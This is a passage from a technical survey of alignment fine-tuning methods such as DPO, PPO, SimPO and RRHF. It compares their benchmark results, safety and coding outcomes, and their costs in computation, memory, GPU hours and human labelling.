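| Llama 3 8B, reward, Helpful and Harmless | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3 8B, reward, PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3 8B, reward, HelpSteer2 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 8B, reward, UltraFeedback | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B, IFEval | 0.5 | 1.7 |

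In the Tülu row, the effect of the data is the average gap between two of the five datasets. In the Llama rows, it is the median gain from removing pairs by majority vote, across the eight losses that Yeh and Li tested. In the Mistral rows, it is the average gap between two of the six training sets that Yao and colleagues used with KTO. The previous table leaves out two of those six sets.

Data had a larger effect than the loss in three rows, a smaller effect in two, and about the same effect in two. The rows disagree partly because "data" covers both replacing a dataset and cleaning one, and replacing it can change the model much more. The evidence that data matters more is therefore strongest for choosing between whole datasets and weak for cleaning a dataset already chosen.

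Several features of the studies also affect the balance:

- Yeh and Li used one set of training settings for all eight losses. Some losses may have suffered from unsuitable settings, which would exaggerate the gap between them.
- The measure matters. In the study by Ivison and colleagues, PPO led DPO by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but by only 0.7 on the average of six skills. SimPO's large lead also comes from chat benchmarks.
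- On IFEval, the agreement filter accounts for most of the effect of the data. Without it, the other five training sets lie within 1.2 points of each other. Yao and colleagues developed that filter, as Meng and colleagues developed SimPO.
- Only the Mistral scores come with a measure of variation between runs. Some of the Llama results look unstable. After the same cleaning step, ORPO's reward on UltraFeedback jumped from 4.04 to 6.51, while CPO's on HelpSteer2 fell from 6.92 to 4.31.

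The answer also depends on where a developer starts. For Tülu 2, moving from the Helpful and Harmless data to UltraFeedback with separate scores raised DPO's average from 58.1 to 61.0. Once the data was good, the larger remaining improvement came from moving from DPO to PPO, which added 1.2 points. Using a reward model with 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion added 0.6, mostly through better maths performance.

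The prompts come last in the ranking, but they had the largest effect in one case. Adding maths and coding prompts to PPO training lowered Tülu 2's average by only 0.4. On a model built from Llama 3 8B, the same change lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. When Ivison and colleagues used only prompts from the GSM8K training set, with a large reward model, Tülu 2's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62%.

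### When the choice of loss made the difference

DPO did especially badly when the training responses were unlike the model's own. Xu and colleagues took a Llama 2 7B model that had learned from Alpaca's instructions and trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF. PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55.4%. Better data then closed most of the gap:

| Training | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 55.4% |
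| After SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% |
| Also without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, after four rounds | 99.9% |

On safety alone, a developer could have fixed the problem by changing either the data or the algorithm. But PPO's answers were also much more helpful, and none of the versions that reached at least 95% safety matched their helpfulness.

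On hard programming problems, DPO failed even with nearly perfect labels. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama on APPS, a set of programming problems with test cases. The reward for PPO was 10 if a program passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. Iterative DPO learned from pairs of programs labelled correct or incorrect by the same tests. The table shows the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts.

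| Model size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

Iterative DPO made all three models worse. PPO helped only the larger two, so it wasn't enough by itself to improve every model. On CodeContest, a harder dataset, ordinary DPO used the correct and incorrect programs supplied with the data. The resulting 34B model solved no problems and often wrote meaningless code, while the SFT model solved 15.2% and the PPO model 22.4%. The zero score suggests that training collapsed, which a lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have prevented.

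PPO's success on code depended heavily on its settings. With a batch of 64 and no other adjustments, the 34B model solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half of what it had solved before PPO. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy to 44.4%. Without these changes, PPO would have scored 16 points below iterative DPO instead of 10 points above it.

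## What each method costs in computation, memory and data

Papers that report costs use different measures. *FIGA* reports its ChatGPT bill, Yuan and colleagues report hours on eight GPUs for RRHF, and *ORPO* (2024) compares numbers of forward passes. To make the methods comparable, the estimates below use a single unit. Measured run times then show where the estimates are wrong.

### A common unit

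A forward pass runs a text through the network, and a backward pass then computes how to change each parameter. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard approximation in which a forward pass through a network with $P$ parameters takes $2P$ arithmetic operations per token, and a forward and backward pass together take $6P$. Training on a text therefore takes three times as many operations as a forward pass alone. In principle, generating a text takes the same number of operations as a forward pass over it, because the network processes each new token once.

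Take 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens, responses of 300 tokens and a model with 8 billion parameters. Reading one response per prompt, along with the prompt itself, means processing 10,000 × 400 = 4 million tokens. That takes 4 × 10⁶ × 2 × 8 × 10⁹ = 6.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is one unit here. For one pass over the data:

- SFT trains on one response per prompt, which costs 3 units.
- DPO trains on two responses (6 units), and the reference model reads both (2 units), for a total of 8.
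- RRHF, as Yuan and colleagues ran it, generates four responses (4 units). The reward model reads these and the two from the dataset (6 units), and the model trains on all six (18 units), for a total of 28.
- PPO generates one response (1 unit), which the reward, reference and value models each read (3 units). It then trains the policy and the value model (6 units). Training the reward model on 10,000 pairs beforehand costs another 6, for a total of 16.

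A network in training needs memory for four numbers per parameter: the parameter, its gradient and two running averages that the usual optimiser keeps. At two bytes per number, these take 64 GB for this model, while a frozen copy takes 16 GB. Training also needs memory for intermediate results, which depends on the length and number of texts in a batch.

The table applies both rules to the main methods, with 8 billion parameters assumed for every network except SePO's oracle (1.1 billion) and the distillation teacher (32 billion).

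| Method | Memory | Preparation, units | Training, units | Total | Judgements or texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 64 GB | 0 | 3 | 3 | 10,000 good answers |
| LIMA | 64 GB | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1,000 carefully chosen answers |
| SimPO, ORPO | 64 GB | 0 | 6 | 6 | preference labels |
| DPO, TDPO | 80 GB | 0 | 8 | 8 | preference labels |
| SePO | 64 GB | 2 | 6 | 8 | preference labels |
| Dromedary | 64 GB | 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 principles and a few examples |
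| On-policy distillation | 128 GB | 0 | 8 | 8 | a teacher model |
| FIGA | 64 GB | 3 | 6 | 9 | reference answers and ChatGPT's edits |
| PPO | 160 GB | 6 | 10 | 16 | preference labels |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 192 GB | 12 | 12 | 24 | labels on spans and preferences |
| RRHF | 64 GB | 10 | 18 | 28 | a reward model or rankings |

RRHF needs little memory for its networks, but it needs the most computation because all six responses to a prompt pass through the model. Comparing them in 15 pairs adds almost no computation. The six responses must also be in memory together, and Yuan and colleagues could fit only one prompt at a time on an 80 GB GPU. They list this as a limitation compared with PPO.

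Dromedary's total leaves out the computation needed to generate the prompts, and it counts processing the shared text of principles and examples, about 1,800 tokens, only once. Reprocessing that text for each prompt would add 4.5 units.

### Doing without the reference model

*ORPO* correctly describes its method as needing two forward passes per pair, half as many as DPO. But both methods also need two backward passes, which each take about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total falls by only 25%, from the equivalent of eight forward passes to six. Meng and colleagues measured a similar saving for SimPO, which took about 20% less time than DPO to train Llama 3 8B on eight H100 GPUs.

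The memory saving is smaller. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) reports peak memory per GPU in that set-up as 77 GB for DPO and 69 GB for SimPO, which is 10% less. The frozen model needs no gradients or running averages, so it was never the largest use of memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates a saving of 70 to 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, or one to two bytes per parameter. It also warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO in aggressive training, and one failed run would use more computation than the 2 units saved.

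DPO can avoid most of this overhead. Its loss needs only one number per response from the reference model, the summed log-probability, and that number never changes. A developer can run the reference model over the data once, store 20,000 numbers (about 80 KB) and remove the model from memory before training. Over three epochs, DPO then takes 20 units of computation instead of 24. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO can be as memory-efficient as SimPO if the reference passes run separately.

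Storing the reference model's outputs in advance is harder for TDPO, because its KL terms require the reference model's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, 20,000 responses of 300 tokens would take 6 million positions × 128,000 probabilities × 2 bytes, or about 1.5 TB. Storing the reference model's final hidden state instead (4,096 numbers per position) would reduce this to about 49 GB, but the training code would have to recompute the probabilities at each step. Keeping the reference model loaded is usually simpler.

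ORPO can also skip the SFT stage, since its loss includes an SFT term. If the SFT set is large, this would save more than dropping the reference model. However, Meng and colleagues found that ORPO gave better results when it started from a model already trained with SFT.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

SePO trains on 30% of the tokens, but this doesn't cut the computation by 70%. To predict a selected token, the network has to process all the text before it, and the backward pass runs through the same text. If "Canberra" is the only selected token, "The capital is" still takes as much computation as before. Only the tokens after the last selected one can be dropped.

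The other possible saving is in the output layer, which turns the internal state into a score for each vocabulary token. In Llama 3 8B, this layer holds about 6.5% of the parameters, so skipping it for 70% of the tokens saves under 5% of the computation. SePO also requires training an oracle and scoring the data, which brings its total computation to about the same as DPO's. If the oracle already existed, SePO would take 25% less computation than DPO. The saving of up to 60% in GPU hours that SePO's developers claim must therefore come from something else, such as fewer training steps.

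### Measured run times

| Run | Hardware | Time | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF, sampling four responses per prompt | 8 A100 | 4–6 hours | 32–48 |
| RRHF, three epochs of training | 8 A100 | 4–6 hours | 32–48 |
| RRHF, online variant | 8 A100 | about 30 hours | about 240 |
| DPO, Qwen3-8B, 61,000 pairs, one epoch | 4 L40S | nearly 12 hours | nearly 48 |
| DPO, Llama 3.1 8B, 63,452 pairs, one epoch | H20 | not reported | 33.6 |

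The RRHF figures come from Yuan and colleagues, who used models with 7 billion parameters. The Qwen3 run comes from Wedgwood and colleagues, who used DPO as a baseline for their method. The last row comes from *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

We can't rank RRHF and DPO by these GPU hours because the runs used different length limits and different GPUs. Yuan and colleagues cut prompts and responses to 192 tokens, while Zhang and colleagues allowed 4,096. Even the two DPO runs, which used similar data and models of the same size, took 7.9 and 5.3 GPU hours per 10,000 pairs.

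The RRHF figures are more useful for comparing generation with training. Generating four responses and training for three epochs on six responses each took 4 to 6 hours, although the unit count is 4 for generation and 54 for training. Generation therefore took about 13 times as long per unit, because training processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, whereas generation produces them one after another and leaves much of the GPU idle. This factor is probably too high for current systems, since inference software has become much faster since 2023. Generation still took most of the time in the 2026 work on on-policy distillation.

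This also explains most of the online variant's run time. Sampling new responses in each of three epochs would take 12 to 18 hours and training another 4 to 6. Scoring the responses and switching between generation and training probably account for the rest of the 30 hours. PPO also generates text during training, so the online variant is a better guide to PPO's run time than the unit count, although PPO samples one response per prompt instead of four. Long reasoning answers require far more computation. Reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, for example, took 17,920 GPU hours.

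The unit count can also be wrong for methods that generate no text. Wedgwood and colleagues compared an older fine-tuning pipeline with their own method, which steers a model's internal states without changing its weights. By unit count, the pipeline should have needed 4.47 times as much computation as their method, but it took 11.5 times as long on the same GPU. They attributed the difference to overheads such as padding short texts to a fixed length.

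These figures exclude failed and exploratory runs. Xu and colleagues' PPO results on code depended on three additions to the basic set-up, and a developer who has to find such settings uses more computation with every trial run. DPO needs tuning too. Wedgwood and colleagues say that a wider search might have improved their DPO baseline.

### What human judgements cost

For small models, human labels cost far more than computation. Fine-Grained RLHF paid annotators $1.65 per prompt for preferences that took 6 minutes each, so labeling 10,000 prompts would take 1,000 hours and cost $16,500. A written answer, which took 15 minutes in ASQA, would cost $4.13 at the same hourly pay.

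| For 10,000 prompts, unless stated | Human work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written by people | 2,500 hours | $41,250 |
| 1,000 answers written by people | 250 hours | $4,125 |
| Preference labels from people | 1,000 hours | $16,500 |
| ChatGPT's edits for FIGA | none | $12 |
| DPO training, at 8 GPU hours | none | $24 |

The last row assumes $3 per GPU hour and the speed of the Qwen3 run. If people supply the labels, replacing DPO with RRHF changes the total by about 1%, even if generation is as slow as in Yuan and colleagues' runs. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about nine times as much computation per token, but computation would still be a small part of the total cost. SFT, the cheapest method to run, becomes the most expensive if people write all 10,000 answers. LIMA avoided most of that expense by taking 750 of its 1,000 examples from websites. At the ASQA rate, the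 200 answers its developers wrote would have cost about $825, though the answers were long and the developers also spent time selecting examples.

Computation matters again when a model produces the labels. FIGA's edits cost about half as much as one DPO run, although this estimate uses 2023 prices and excludes the cost of producing the reference answers, which already existed. Finer labels need more model calls. 2D-DPO used a separate GPT-4o prompt for each of five aspects, so labelling both responses in 10,000 pairs takes at least 100,000 calls.

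### What it costs to select data

Training on a subset of the data saves less computation than it seems to, because choosing the subset also takes computation. Qi and colleagues choose pairs by their implicit reward gap, which requires two models to read both responses in every pair. If each model has 8 billion parameters, this takes 4 units. Training on the selected 10% takes another 0.8, for a total of 4.8 units, compared with 8 for DPO on all the pairs. The saving is therefore 40% rather than 90%. It grows if the developer reuses the subset, as Qi and colleagues suggest, because each later run takes only 0.8 units. But the method requires an aligned model to begin with, and making one with DPO would take 8 units.

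Cleaning by majority vote, which Yeh and Li found most reliable, can take more computation than training. Six reward models each process two responses, which takes 12 units of computation if all six are as large as the model being trained.

Zhang and colleagues measured these costs. Each pair in their dataset is labelled for only one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, and the preferred response may be worse in other ways. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model to estimate the missing labels, then kept the 30% of pairs on which the qualities agreed most. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o as the judge.

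| DPO training data | GPU hours, including selection | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 33.6 | 21.1% |
| Random 30% | 10.1 | 19.6% |
| 30% selected with the reward model | 18.6 | 26.1% |
| 30% selected with existing ratings | 10.1 | 25.4% |

Selection took 8.5 GPU hours, almost as long as training on the subset. On HelpSteer, a smaller dataset, selecting half the pairs cut the total only from 10.0 to 8.7 GPU hours. Quality is the better reason to select, since the selected 30% beat the full set by 5 points here. The version in the last row needed no reward model, and its selection took almost no computation, because UltraFeedback comes with ratings for every quality. A developer starting without such ratings would have to pay for them. Zhang and colleagues built the conflicts into this dataset by picking one quality at random for each pair, which favours a method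 designed to remove conflicts.

### Starting from pairs or from a reward model

Much of the cost depends on what data and models a developer already has. The next table compares two common starting points, again for 10,000 prompts. With ranked pairs, SFT trains on the chosen responses, the ranking methods train on the pairs, and PPO first has to train a reward model. With only a reward model and the prompts, the current model has to write the responses. For each prompt, SFT uses the best of four responses, DPO and SimPO use a pair, RRHF uses four, and PPO uses one. The last column counts generation as 13 times slower than reading, as in the RRHF runs.

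| Method | Ranked pairs exist | Only a reward model exists | Same, with slow generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 | 11 | 59 |
| SimPO | 6 | 10 | 34 |
| DPO | 8 | 12 | 36 |
| RRHF | 6 | 20 | 68 |
| PPO | 16 | 10 | 22 |

PPO goes from needing the most computation to needing the least, or tied for the least if generation is fast, because it learns from every response it generates, while SFT on the best of four discards three quarters of them. This ranking holds only for one round of responses. A second round would double PPO's computation in the last column to 44 units, more than DPO's, and each further training pass over the same responses adds 6 units. PPO also needs twice as much memory as DPO in either case, so a developer with few GPUs may not be able to run it.

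A developer with a reward model could also skip training and use best-of-four sampling. Each request then needs three extra responses and four scores, which adds 7 units per 10,000 requests. RRHF on four responses takes 20 units once, so it uses less computation in total after about 29,000 requests. But when Yuan and colleagues trained Alpaca with RRHF on only its own four samples per prompt, the average reward rose to −1.08, about half the improvement that best-of-four sampling gave. A service with few users might reasonably choose best-of-four sampling instead.
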